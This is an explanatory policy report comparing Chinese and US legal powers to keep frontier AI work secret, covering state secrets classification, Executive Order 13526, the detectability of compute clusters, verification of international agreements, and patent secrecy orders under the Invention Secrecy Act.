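# Secrecy powers over AI in China and the United States

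## What does it mean for AI development to be secret?

Secrecy powers are a government's legal powers to keep information from the public or to require others to do so. China and the United States both have such powers, including China's law on state secrets and several American statutes from the 1950s, and both could apply them to artificial intelligence (AI). They would be most likely to apply them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the research and engineering that produce them.

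"Secret" is imprecise here because AI development can be partly hidden, or hidden from only some people. A laboratory can sell a model while hiding how the model was trained, and a ministry can know about a project that journalists have never heard of. "Opacity" is a more exact term, meaning that a specified audience cannot learn what AI work exists and what it can do. Anyone using the term must specify which part of the work is hidden, who hid it, and from whom.

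### Which parts can a developer or a government hide?

A general-purpose AI model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, from writing text to operating a computer. Building a leading one from scratch now costs a developer hundreds of millions of dollars in data, specialised staff and compute (the chips and infrastructure that do the calculating), according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The developer also needs training methods, and ends up with a finished model and tests of what it can do.

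Methods take up the least room. A new one may be only a few pages of mathematics and code, and discovering it may leave little trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites a study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a model from a Chinese company. Developers had worked out about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips supply, and Scher knows of no technique that would reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a laboratory that wants to be sure of a method has to test it on more chips, which outsiders are more likely to notice.

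Keeping even a small finding secret can matter a great deal. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes a history of US classification about a measurement that physicists chose not to publish around 1940. The measurement indicated that carbon would work very well as the moderator in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

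Training data leaves no trace outside the company either, and companies disclose little about it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 developers from the United States, China and elsewhere a score out of 100 for how much information they make public. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 the year before, though the index had changed its indicators in between. Training data and training compute were among the subjects the companies disclosed least about.

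Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. Keeping them secret can therefore protect against misuse. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes how a thief could strip out the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version, and how a rival state could steal the weights and wipe out what may be years of technological advantage. Some developers choose to publish their weights, but these open-weight models may be public in few other respects. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential companies that release weights, averaged only 30 in the index of Wan and colleagues. Nobody can recall weights after release, so a government that wants to keep a model secret has to act before then.

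Evaluations are tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Developers publish many results, but seldom enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test, and an outsider cannot test a model at all without access to it. Outside testing is hardest for models that a company uses only internally. A product on the market generates user reports, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use generates none of these, and that regulators have no reliable way of their own to find out which internal systems exist or how capable they are.

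Compute is harder to hide because large numbers of chips use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. The buildings that house them need cooling equipment, backup generators and substations that are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research organisation combines these images with building permits, air-quality permits and company statements. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a wide margin of error (30% to 79%). The approach also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing performance of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

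*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest detectable facility at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, a site that draws about 10 megawatts. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at a hundredth, everything fits in a 12-metre container. The threshold rests on a single open study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If someone were, they would not rule out a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents going undetected, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

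Satellite images can locate a data centre, but they reveal little about the models inside it. Even when analysts at Epoch AI have measured a data centre well, they sometimes cannot tell who uses it or what share of it they use, because the rental agreements are often secret.

### Three sources of secrecy

The secrecy that Wan and colleagues measured is commercial confidentiality. A company keeps a method or dataset secret because competitors would copy it, and its contracts require staff to keep it secret too. The company doesn't need a government official to decide anything, and it can end the secrecy whenever it likes.

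Classification is a formal government decision that information is secret. It comes with a secrecy level, a duration and penalties for disclosure. Someone who holds classified information cannot choose to publish it, even if publication would be good for business or science.

A government can also restrict the transfer or release of technology without declaring anything secret. It forbids people to pass a chip, a file or a service to certain recipients, or requires them to get permission first. The familiar form is export control, which requires permission before technology goes to foreign persons or places. A government may also order a company to take a model out of use, which can leave the model's existence public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, mentions that the Trump administration required the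 developer Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Mark and Scher distinguish classifying AI research from requiring government approval to train a model, release its weights or sell access to it, and they expect US courts to treat the two differently. They think classification would be a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which American courts presume unconstitutional. They expect approval rules to face an easier test. Courts could therefore let the government block a model's release but not the publication of the paper that explains it.

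It can be hard for outsiders to tell why a laboratory has stopped publishing. It may be guarding a trade secret, obeying a secrecy order or waiting for a licence, and the order may itself be secret. A halt in publication is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of a state program.

### Hidden from whom?

Governments sometimes know a lot about AI models that the public does not. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. An executive order of June 2026 adds a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, so the public may not see the method or the results.

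Legislatures and courts are a separate audience because they can act on what they learn. A committee of cleared legislators may review a program every year, or a judge may examine it in a closed hearing, without voters knowing anything about it. If neither legislators nor judges have access, only the executive oversees the program.

Scher doubts that AI companies' security would withstand a well-resourced government. A rival state's spies may therefore know more about a company's unreleased model than the company's own regulators do, since the regulators usually have to wait for the company to tell them.

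International AI inspectors exist so far only in proposals. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out ways to check what a data centre has been computing without handing over the model, the data or the code. The checks would use features built into the chips or devices attached to them. If these methods worked, a project could remain confidential and still be open to verification. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that determined states could probably get round the hardware checks until engineers have done much more work on them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest physical inspection as a substitute in the meantime, which would require states to give inspectors more access.

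### Secrecy and agreements between states

The comparison between China and the United States matters mainly because of agreements they have not yet made. Their existing agreements are modest. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that in September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency", and notes that the measures come with no enforcement or verification. The channel was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks an arms control treaty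 for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. If China and the United States agreed to cap the size of training runs, or to hold back models above some level of danger, inspectors could watch the laboratories and data centres that each side had declared. But secrecy law allows a government to move work into a classified program, where inspectors could not monitor it unless they found the program. Scher considers data centres unknown to inspectors the hardest problem in verifying limits on AI research, and one that becomes more serious as AI systems learn to do the research themselves. A covert project would then need chips but hardly any scientists, so fewer people could reveal it.

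Even if neither side cheats, a government that knows its rival could lawfully hide such a program, and cannot check whether it has, may start one of its own as insurance. People disagree about whether the danger is greater on one side.

States may not be able to hide frontier AI work at will. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, points out that even classified programs have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some stage. Koopmanschap and Barten start from an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which analysts have traced 15.7 million to an owning company. They believe further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, and take that as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. This ceiling is not very reassuring, because a million chips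 is still a lot. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the size of the risk from secret projects among its open research questions.

### Five questions and a test case

Secrecy powers differ in ways that their names do not reveal. Five questions bring the differences out.

1. What triggers the power? It may take an act by the developer, such as filing a patent application or signing a contract, or a decision by an official. A few powers attach to a subject as soon as anyone works on it.
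2. Does it reach privately funded work? Companies pay for much of frontier AI themselves, and a power that covers only the government's own information would miss what they find.
3. Who decides? A head of state, a security agency, a patent examiner and a company's own compliance office will draw the line in different places.
4. Who can contest the decision, and before whom? A right of appeal is worth less if the person under the order may not describe the secret to a lawyer.
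5. Does the public record show its use? A statute proves that a government may act, and a published count of orders proves that it has acted. Where the authorities publish nothing, outsiders are left with inference.

A hypothetical case makes the answers for China and the United States easier to compare. Two identical private laboratories, one in each country, take no government money, have no government contracts and employ nobody with a security clearance. Staff at each laboratory discover a training method that cuts the compute needed to produce a given model to a tenth, and they confirm that it works at scale. They then use it to train a model that turns out to be very good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

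The company now has a method and a model, and a government might want to control either. The method is an idea that the company could patent, publish or keep secret. The model is a set of weights that the company could release for anyone to download, sell access to, or use only in-house. A government power that covers one does not necessarily cover the other.

The tenfold saving gives a government its own motive for secrecy, since a rival that learned the method could get ten times as much training out of the chips it already has. It also makes the training harder to detect. A three-month run that used to occupy 100,000 H100-equivalents would now need 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten think a run of the original size is difficult to conceal, but the new one is about the smallest that satellites find reliably. On the day the staff finish their tests, nobody outside the laboratory knows about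 the method or the model, and only the company's own discretion keeps them secret.

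## What can each government classify, and whose research does that reach?

China and the United States classify information on similar grounds and at similar levels of secrecy, but they differ in whose information they may classify. China's rules cover, at least on paper, a discovery that a private company makes with its own money, while the American rules cover only information that has some link to the government.

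### How China defines a state secret

China's main secrecy statute is the Law on Guarding State Secrets, which dates from 1988. The legislature last revised it in February 2024, and the revision took effect that May. Article 2 defines a state secret as a matter that has a vital bearing on national security and interests, has been identified as secret through the legal procedure, and may be known only to a limited number of people for a given period (National People's Congress, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets*, 2024, English translation).

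Article 13 lists the fields in which such secrets can arise:

- major policy decisions on state affairs
- national defence and the armed forces
- diplomacy and foreign affairs
- economic and social development
- science and technology
- state security and criminal investigation
- anything else that the national secrecy authority decides to include

Political parties' secrets also count if they meet the same test, which is whether a leak could harm the country's security and interests in politics, the economy, defence, foreign affairs or similar areas. The law does not mention artificial intelligence by name, but AI falls under science and technology, which is on the list.

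China has three levels of secrecy, which in English translation have the same names as the American ones. Information is top secret if a leak would do extremely serious harm, secret if it would do serious harm, and confidential if it would do harm. Unless other rules provide otherwise, the secrecy lasts at most 30 years for top secret information, 20 years for secret and 10 years for confidential. Officials can extend a period before it runs out. If they cannot fix a period, they must set a condition for ending the secrecy instead.

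### Who classifies, and from what list

NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature, compares the 2010 and 2024 versions of the country's state secrets law. Under both, central and provincial bodies can classify information at all three levels of secrecy, and city-level bodies can classify it at the lower two. They can also delegate the power to other organisations. The 2024 revision also lets the national or a provincial secrecy authority grant the power directly in special cases.

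The National Administration of State Secrets Protection (国家保密局, "the secrecy bureau") later issued more detailed rules on managing classification, *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025). A delegation of the power to classify now normally lasts at most five years. A body can delegate the power to an organisation that does classified work for it, or to one that often produces secrets, which the bureau defines as an average of at least six new ones a year over three years. The employee handling a matter proposes a classification level, a duration and a list of people who may know it. The organisation's head, or someone the head has designated, approves the proposal and records the grounds in writing.

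Officials classify information using secrecy catalogues, which fix categories of secret in advance, rather than working directly from the definition in Article 2. The secrecy bureau writes the civilian catalogues, alone or with the relevant central ministry, and the Central Military Commission writes the military ones. Each entry gives the item's name, secrecy level and duration, who may know it, and what rank of organisation can produce it. An official who finds an item in the catalogue must use the level given there. Some entries have no fixed end date, and an organisation needs approval from the central body that wrote the catalogue to declassify those items.

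A catalogue of state secrets could settle whether China's government treats methods for training large models as secret, but outsiders may be unable to see it. The law requires officials to publish the catalogues only "within the relevant scope", which can mean among the organisations that use them, and a catalogue can itself be a state secret. The United States has a milder version of this problem because its agencies keep some of their classification guides classified.

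A subject missing from the catalogues can still be classified. The State Council (国务院), China's cabinet, set out the procedure in *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), the implementing regulations in force since 1 September 2024. If a matter meets the law's definition of a state secret but no catalogue covers it, the organisation must choose a provisional level, start protecting the matter, and report it within ten working days. The national secrecy bureau or its provincial counterpart then has ten working days to decide. A new kind of AI result could become secret this way before any catalogue listed it.

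Pieces of data that are harmless separately can become a state secret once an organisation collects or links them, and the 2024 revision requires the organisation to protect the result. The secrecy bureau's 2025 rules cover combined data that reaches a certain precision or scale and meets the law's test but doesn't appear in a catalogue. They require the organisation to protect this data and report it to the central body in charge of the field. The rules give no number for either threshold. A large training dataset on a sensitive subject, such as the power grid, could plausibly cross them.

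### What people with access must do

Every citizen and company in China has a duty to keep state secrets. For posts that involve secrets, employers also vet people before they start, train them, and have them sign a written undertaking. People in these posts need permission to leave the country, and the authorities must refuse it if they believe the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. After leaving such a post, people enter a restricted period, during which rules limit the jobs they may take and their travel abroad. They must keep the secrets even after that period ends. The law provides for compensation to people whose rights these restrictions limit.

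China also recognises a lower category called "work secrets". These are matters that government bodies and organisations handling state secrets produce or obtain while performing their functions. They could do some harm if they leaked, but do not qualify as state secrets. A company's training method would not become a work secret merely because it is valuable, but information that a regulator had collected about it might.

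### Can a privately funded result become a Chinese state secret?

The rules that matter most for private AI research predate the 2024 revision. In November 2015 the Ministry of Science and Technology and the secrecy bureau (科学技术部、国家保密局) issued *科学技术保密规定* (2015), a set of provisions on science and technology secrets that appears still to be in force. The provisions cover plans, programmes, projects and results, including results produced by individuals as well as organisations, and they set no condition about who paid for the work.

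Under Article 9 of the provisions, a scientific or technical matter must become a state secret if it bears on national security and interests and a leak could do any of four things: weaken the country's defence or public security, lower its international competitiveness in science and technology, hold back long-term economic and social development, or damage its reputation, rights and foreign relations. The second condition is by far the easiest for a commercial discovery to meet, because even a discovery with no military use meets it if other countries would gain an advantage from learning of it.

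Officials may not classify something that is already public in China or abroad, or whose spread they could not effectively control. They also may not classify something that is not internationally competitive and has no connection with defence or public security. Traditional crafts already in circulation are also exempt.

In the hypothetical case, a leak of the Chinese laboratory's cheaper training method would help rival countries, so it could well lower China's competitiveness. The method isn't public, and while only a few staff know it, the company can control who learns it. None of the exclusions applies. The procedure in Article 15 would then run as follows:

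1. The company protects the method at once, before any official has decided whether it is secret.
2. A company without power to classify applies to a parent organisation that has it. If there is no parent organisation, it applies to the government department responsible for its field, and if there is no such department, to the science and technology department of its province.
3. The official who classifies the method fixes its name, level, duration and key points, along with the group of people who may know it.

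An individual inventor has the result evaluated and tested, and applies to the provincial department once the tests confirm that it is mature and reliable.

The key points are the parts the company must protect, and the provisions specifically mention technical know-how, parameters and processes. Science and technology secrets should not normally be classified as top secret unless a leak would do especially serious harm. The method would probably receive one of the two lower classification levels, with an initial term of up to 20 years.

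If the method were classified, the company would need the classifying body's approval to transfer it to another company inside China. It would need approval from a higher department to export the method, use it to set up a company abroad or work on it with a foreign-owned firm. The staff could not present the method at an open conference. If the work became a classified project, the company could not normally employ foreigners on it. Under Article 38, employers awarding prizes or promotions may not hold it against researchers that their secret work is unpublished. Secret work can also receive a special kind of patent in some cases, which the next section covers.

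The same test could apply to the model that the laboratory trained. A model that is very good at breaking into software has an obvious connection with defence and public security. But if the company had already released the weights publicly, officials could no longer control who had them, and the exclusion would apply. The 2025 rules protect lawfully published material, so a company that rushed to publish to escape classification might still be punished, even if officials had to give up on keeping the model secret.

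### How firm is that power over private companies?

One doubt about the Chinese rules is whether they cover ordinary private companies. The secrecy law places most of its duties on state bodies and on organisations that deal with state secrets. This wording is circular, because a commercial laboratory with no secret work is not obviously such an organisation until it produces a secret. However, the rules include an application route for organisations with neither a parent nor a responsible department, which suggests that the drafters had those outside the state system in mind. The separate route for individuals also makes it hard to argue that the rules cover only state institutes.

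The second doubt concerns trade secrets. Article 29 of the 2025 rules bars officials from classifying commercial secrets, work secrets or private personal information as state secrets. A company that had kept its training method confidential to stay ahead of competitors could reasonably call it a commercial secret, so a strict reading of the article would exempt most of the valuable research at private AI companies. But the article could also mean only that officials may not use classification to protect ordinary business information. A method that meets the 2015 test would then be a state secret whatever the company called it. The secrecy bureau's rules do not settle which reading is correct. The strict reading fits badly with a duty on private parties to submit results of national importance, since those results will often be commercially valuable too.

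The third doubt is whether officials could classify the method if the company did not apply. The 2015 provisions make whoever produced the result responsible for the first step, and the company might not realise it had anything to submit, especially if it could not read the relevant catalogue. Under the 2025 rules, a higher body or responsible department can make the decision itself if it finds that a lower organisation has classified something wrongly. It is unclear whether a private company counts as a lower organisation for this purpose. In practice, a company that received a request from its regulator would have little reason to argue that it did not count.

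The text therefore allows a privately funded result to become a Chinese state secret, though a company would have an argument against it. Provincial science departments and central ministries report the science secrets they have created, changed or ended to the national science authority by the end of each year. The provisions do not require anyone to publish those reports, so outsiders have no official count of how many private results have been classified.

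### What the United States can classify

The American system has a different legal basis. Its main rules come from the president, in *Executive Order 13526*, which Barack Obama signed in 2009 and which appears still to be in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the information involved as "government-held", and this is the most important limit on how far the rules reach private research.

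An official can classify information for the first time only if four conditions hold. The official must have classification authority, which comes from the president directly or by delegation. The information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. The information must also fall into one of the order's listed categories. Finally, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

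The US categories could cover AI. They include military plans and weapons, intelligence methods, cryptology, and the weaknesses of systems that matter to national security. They also include "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", which is about as broad as the science and technology entry in China's law. An earlier White House order, *Executive Order 12958*, used the same phrase. The classification levels are also similar to China's. Information is top secret if its disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage, secret if it could cause serious damage, and confidential if it could cause damage.

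The second condition protects the American laboratory, which has no ties to the government. The order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information, and no agency originated the method. Even an official certain that the discovery would damage national security if it spread could not classify it under this order. The same applies to the model's weights.

American rules contain a duty that resembles Article 15 of the Chinese provisions. If someone without classification authority produces information that they believe needs classifying, they must protect it and send it to the appropriate agency, which has 30 days to decide. But this duty covers only an agency's employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, while the Chinese provisions do not require a prior tie to the state.

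The US government can classify what it learns about a private model. If a federal agency tests a laboratory's model and writes a report on which networks the model can break into, officials can classify the report because the agency produced it. They could classify the results of the cyber tests ordered in June 2026 on this basis, even for a model that anyone can buy. Later sections cover secrecy orders on private inventions through the patent system, the separate statute for nuclear information, and the secrecy terms that companies accept in classified contracts.

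### The protection for basic and fundamental research

The order lets officials classify basic scientific research information only if it is clearly related to national security and meets the order's other conditions. This restriction would help a university mathematician more than it would help a frontier laboratory. A method for training powerful models more cheaply might not count as basic research, and even if it did, the government could argue that it was clearly related to national security.

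The Reagan administration issued a second protection, National Security Decision Directive 189, in 1985. It followed a dispute over whether Soviet scientists were learning too much from open American research, a question that a National Academies panel examined in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The directive covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Its policy is to keep such research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the funding agency should use classification, and it should decide whether to do so before it awards the money. Unclassified research of this kind should face no restrictions except those a statute imposes.

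The policy clearly applies to a professor who receives a federal grant to study how neural networks learn, but it fits frontier AI companies less well. The directive distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research, whose results a company ordinarily keeps to itself. Most work on training methods at the leading laboratories is now proprietary. The hypothetical laboratory would therefore get little protection from the directive while it kept its method confidential, and would depend on the ownership condition instead.

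That condition has a weakness, since a president can replace an executive order without a vote in Congress, and presidents have changed these rules before. Under the 1982 order that the National Academies reprinted, officials who had reasonable doubt about the right classification level had to protect the information at the higher level until someone with authority decided. Under the 2009 order, officials use the lower level if they have significant doubt about which is right, and they should not classify information at all if they have significant doubt about the need to classify it.

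Deleting the ownership condition would not by itself let officials silence a private citizen, because an executive order directs the government's own officials. They would probably need a statute, and even then a ban on publishing privately produced research would face the constitutional presumption against prior restraint, whereas China's provisions face no comparable barrier.

### Penalties, time limits and challenges

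Both countries set the main prison terms in laws separate from their classification rules. China's are in the Criminal Law, and those of the United States are mostly in the Espionage Act of 1917, which protects national defence information whether or not anyone has formally classified it.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First term of secrecy | Up to 30, 20 or 10 years, depending on the level, unless other rules provide otherwise | Until a date or event the official chooses; 10 years if none is suitable, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough |
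| Longer secrecy | Officials can extend the term; some catalogue entries have no fixed end | Human sources and key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for up to 75 years; other exceptions exist |
| Workplace and administrative penalties | Discipline and confiscation of illegal gains; fines for network operators that mishandle a leak or obstruct an investigation | Reprimand, unpaid suspension, dismissal and loss of access |
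| Prison for disclosure | Up to 3 years in serious cases, 3 to 7 in especially serious ones | Up to 10 years |
| Prison for passing secrets abroad | Usually 5 to 10 years, up to life; death in the gravest cases | Up to life; death in narrow circumstances |
| Challenge by someone with access | Organisations can object to the classifying body, then to the provincial or national secrecy authority; no route for individuals | Individuals can challenge the classification within the agency, then before a panel of several agencies |
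| Challenge by an outsider | No route in the implementing regulations | Anyone can request a declassification review, or sue for records under the Freedom of Information Act |

In both countries, secrecy has a time limit and can end automatically. A Chinese secret at the middle level initially lasts at most 20 years, compared with the American maximum of 25. American law has a firmer end point for old government records. Those with permanent historical value are declassified automatically on the last day of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them, unless an exception applies. In China, the organisation that created a secret can extend its term before it expires.

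A Chinese company that counted as an organisation under the State Council's regulations could challenge the classification of its method, first with the body that classified it and then with the secrecy authorities. During the dispute, it would have to protect the method at the highest level that anyone involved had proposed. The regulations provide no appeal to a court. If someone leaked the method and the case led to a prosecution, the investigators or the court would ask the secrecy authorities, which also enforce the secrecy rules, to determine whether the method was a state secret. Their determination would be a central piece of evidence against the defendant.

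In the United States, an outsider who is refused classified records can challenge the refusal in court. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency can withhold classified records only if they are "in fact properly classified", according to the text in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*. A court can therefore examine whether the agency followed the executive order, including the ownership condition. Judges usually defer to agencies on what would harm national security, so a requester seldom wins on that ground. An outsider can also request a declassification review, but the request must describe the document specifically enough for the agency to find it, which is difficult if the program's existence is secret.

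Under China's rules, an organisation's managers can also face discipline if serious consequences follow from either failing to classify something they should have or classifying something they should not have. The penalty for overclassification discourages excessive secrecy in principle, but a leak is likely to have more visible consequences than an unpublished paper, so it is usually safer for a cautious manager to classify.

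### Is China's definition open-ended?

Foreign companies worried about the revised law when it came out. In JETRO's *最近法規情報* (2024), a legal bulletin from Japan's trade promotion agency, a Beijing law firm advised Japanese companies to work out whether their business involved state secrets and to assess the risk, which suggests that companies could not easily tell what was secret. The firm also warned their staff against saving or sharing secrets, particularly those about defence, high technology and advanced technology, in chat groups.

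Several provisions support that worry. "National security and interests" is a broader test than national security alone and explicitly covers the economy. The seventh field in Article 13 lets the secrecy authority add almost any subject. A company may be unable to read the catalogue that applies to it, and a subject missing from the catalogue can still become secret. For scientific work, a loss of international competitiveness is enough to justify classification.

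In *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, Geotechnopolit takes the opposite view. The author, who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, thinks outsiders have overstated the significance of China's recent security laws. According to the article, most of the 2024 changes update the law for new technology or clarify its wording. The powers to inspect documents and question people, which caused some of the alarm, were already in the 2014 regulations. Work secrets concern government bodies and their staff, and resemble the American category of controlled unclassified information.

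China's state secrets law already allowed commercial research to be classified before it was revised in 2024. The definition of a state secret in Article 2 and the list of seven fields are worded identically in the 2010 and 2024 versions. Legislators did add a requirement that the catalogues be necessary and reasonable, and they replaced a periodic review of existing secrets with an annual one.

Some of Geotechnopolit's reassurances go further than the text of the law. Geotechnopolit argues that marking the secret points in a document prevents one secret sentence from making the whole document secret. The law makes this marking optional in most cases. The 2025 rules require it for classified research projects where officials can identify the points, but the item as a whole still takes the highest level of any point in it. Geotechnopolit also describes the travel restrictions as applying to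 government staff, but they cover anyone whose job involves secrets, which can include a private contractor's employees. The duties on combined data are new to the statute and could affect companies that hold large datasets.

The critics are right about the definition, and Geotechnopolit is mostly right about the revision. The broad provisions that matter to an AI company predate 2024. They are the old list of fields and the 2015 provisions on science. An authorised person has to make each classification decision, record the grounds and set a term. This imposes some discipline, but it controls how officials classify a discovery more than which discoveries they can classify. The American list of subjects is also broad, and an official could fit a cheaper way to train AI models into it without much difficulty. But the American laboratory is safe from classification because the method belongs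 to the company. The Chinese laboratory's best argument is also about whose secret it is, but it rests on one line in the 2025 rules, and the authorities responsible for protecting state secrets would interpret that line.

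## Can a private AI invention be sealed through the patent system?

Both countries can make a private AI invention secret through the patent system, but the United States can do so only if somebody applies for a patent. The hypothetical American laboratory's training method can't be classified because the company owns it, but once the company files for a patent, ownership no longer protects the method from a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* notes that the Act applies even to inventions that a private company owns outright and developed without government support.

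A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, and in return the inventor has to explain it publicly. According to Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, the explanation must be detailed enough for someone with ordinary skill in the field to make and use the invention. The House Committee on Government Operations' investigative report, *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), shows why this worries governments. During the Second World War, the US Navy had a paint that let its ships stay at sea for 18 months. A Navy patent lawyer testified that he could give anyone a barrel of it and they would not soon work out how to make it, but that a patent application was "a book which tells the complete story". Similarly, customers can use an AI model for years without learning how the company trained it, but a patent on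 the training method would disclose it.

### From application to secrecy order

Suppose the American laboratory applies for a patent on its cheaper training method. Staff at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screen every application, including provisional ones, against lists of sensitive technologies that the defence agencies supply. The current list is classified. The Federation of American Scientists obtained the 1971 version through a records request, and Nestor found chemical warfare agents on it, but also inflatable boats, solar generators and any weapons system whose components "would bring about a unique result". The government blacked out almost all of the 2009 version before releasing it. The laboratory therefore cannot find out whether training methods are on the list. The standard application form has a box about secrecy orders, but neither the form nor the regulation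 it cites explains what might lead to one.

If the screeners think disclosure might harm national security, they show the application to the defence agencies, which here include the Department of Energy and NASA as well as the military. An agency that already has a property interest in the invention can skip this stage and request an order itself.

If the agency's head believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the USPTO must issue a secrecy order. The Federation of American Scientists considers this a lower standard than the one for classification, which requires an expectation of damage. In 1980 the House Committee found that the Defense Department had delegated these decisions far down its ranks.

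USPTO's *Secrecy and License To Export* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order that the office can issue. The mildest type controls disclosures that would amount to an illegal export, and it lets the applicant file in certain foreign countries. Another requires the applicant to treat the application like any other classified material. A general order covers cases where neither of these fits, including orders from agencies outside the Defense Department. Under the mildest type, the laboratory could keep using its method and discuss it with American business partners. Under the strictest, it would have to store the application securely and could not tell anyone about it without a permit.

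An order lasts one year, but the agency can have it renewed every year without limit, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that most orders are renewed. From 1950 to 1979 agencies did not need to review orders, because the Act kept them in force during a national emergency and President Truman's emergency proclamation was still in effect. When the House Committee investigated, one application from 1933 had been under an order since 1947.

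The USPTO continues to examine the application while the order is in force. If it finds the invention patentable, it notifies the applicant but does not issue the patent. The laboratory would have no patent to enforce and no right to publish.

The laboratory could petition the USPTO to lift the order, but the USPTO forwards such petitions to the agency that requested the order. If the petition were refused, the laboratory could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Only three appeals reached the secretary between 1958 and 1980, and in each case the order ended before the secretary decided. The USPTO now expects about five petitions a year to lift an order and another 20 to permit a disclosure or change an order's terms. Abandoning the application would not end the order either, because the order applies to the application's subject matter and stays in force.

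Anyone who knowingly violates a secrecy order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both, and the USPTO can treat the patent application as abandoned. A Justice Department witness told the House Committee that the government had never prosecuted anyone for disclosing an invention covered by an order. The courts therefore had no occasion to decide whether the criminal penalty violates the First Amendment. Nestor argues that orders on private inventors may be unconstitutional prior restraints. The next section discusses that question for AI research in general.

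### Could the laboratory file abroad instead?

Filing abroad first would not let the laboratory avoid the screening. An inventor needs a licence to apply for a foreign patent on an invention made in the United States, unless six months have passed since the American application and no secrecy order is in force. The USPTO treats each American application as a request for a licence. An inventor who wants to file abroad first has to petition for one, and the USPTO expects nearly 7,000 such petitions a year.

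An inventor who files abroad without the required licence can lose the right to an American patent. In the talk *Your patent sucks*, patent attorney Hansen (2026) explains that the government wants inventors to file at home first so that it can review their applications. The USPTO expects about 144 petitions a year for a retroactive licence, which mostly suggests that people forget to get one beforehand.

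### What would the government pay?

The Act entitles an applicant to compensation for the damage an order causes, for the government's use of the invention, or both. The laboratory could claim compensation once the USPTO had told it that only the secrecy order was holding up its patent. It would apply to the agency that requested the order and could sue if the offer was too low.

An agency decides whether an invention is dangerous without considering whether it is patentable, so the laboratory could be ordered to keep secret a method that the USPTO considers unpatentable. The laboratory would then never reach the stage at which it could claim compensation.

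Proving the damage is also hard. The laboratory would need to show what other companies would have paid for a method it was not allowed to describe to them. Defence agencies told the House Committee's staff that they paid nothing for secrecy alone if the government was the only intended customer and had not used the invention. That argument would be weaker against an AI laboratory, which has commercial customers and could measure its savings on compute. But if the secrecy order let the laboratory keep using the method in-house, the agency could reply that the laboratory still had most of the benefit.

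Few people have claimed compensation, and claimants have often waited a long time. The House Committee counted 29 claims to the Defense Department between 1945 and 1980, about one for every thousand secrecy orders. The department had refused ten of the claims. International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million in 1961, plus annual licence fees, for a radar invention that had been under an order from 1941 to 1945. The committee concluded that applicants who were rich and persistent enough could "collect eventually".

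Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple, invented a way of spraying liquid from an aircraft to confuse anti-aircraft weapons, and the USPTO issued a secrecy order in 2009. When they asked for compensation, the government sent FBI agents to their house to make sure they understood how serious the matter was, according to court documents and their lawyer, whom Financial Advisor cites. They sued in 2014, and the Air Force settled the next year for $63,000.

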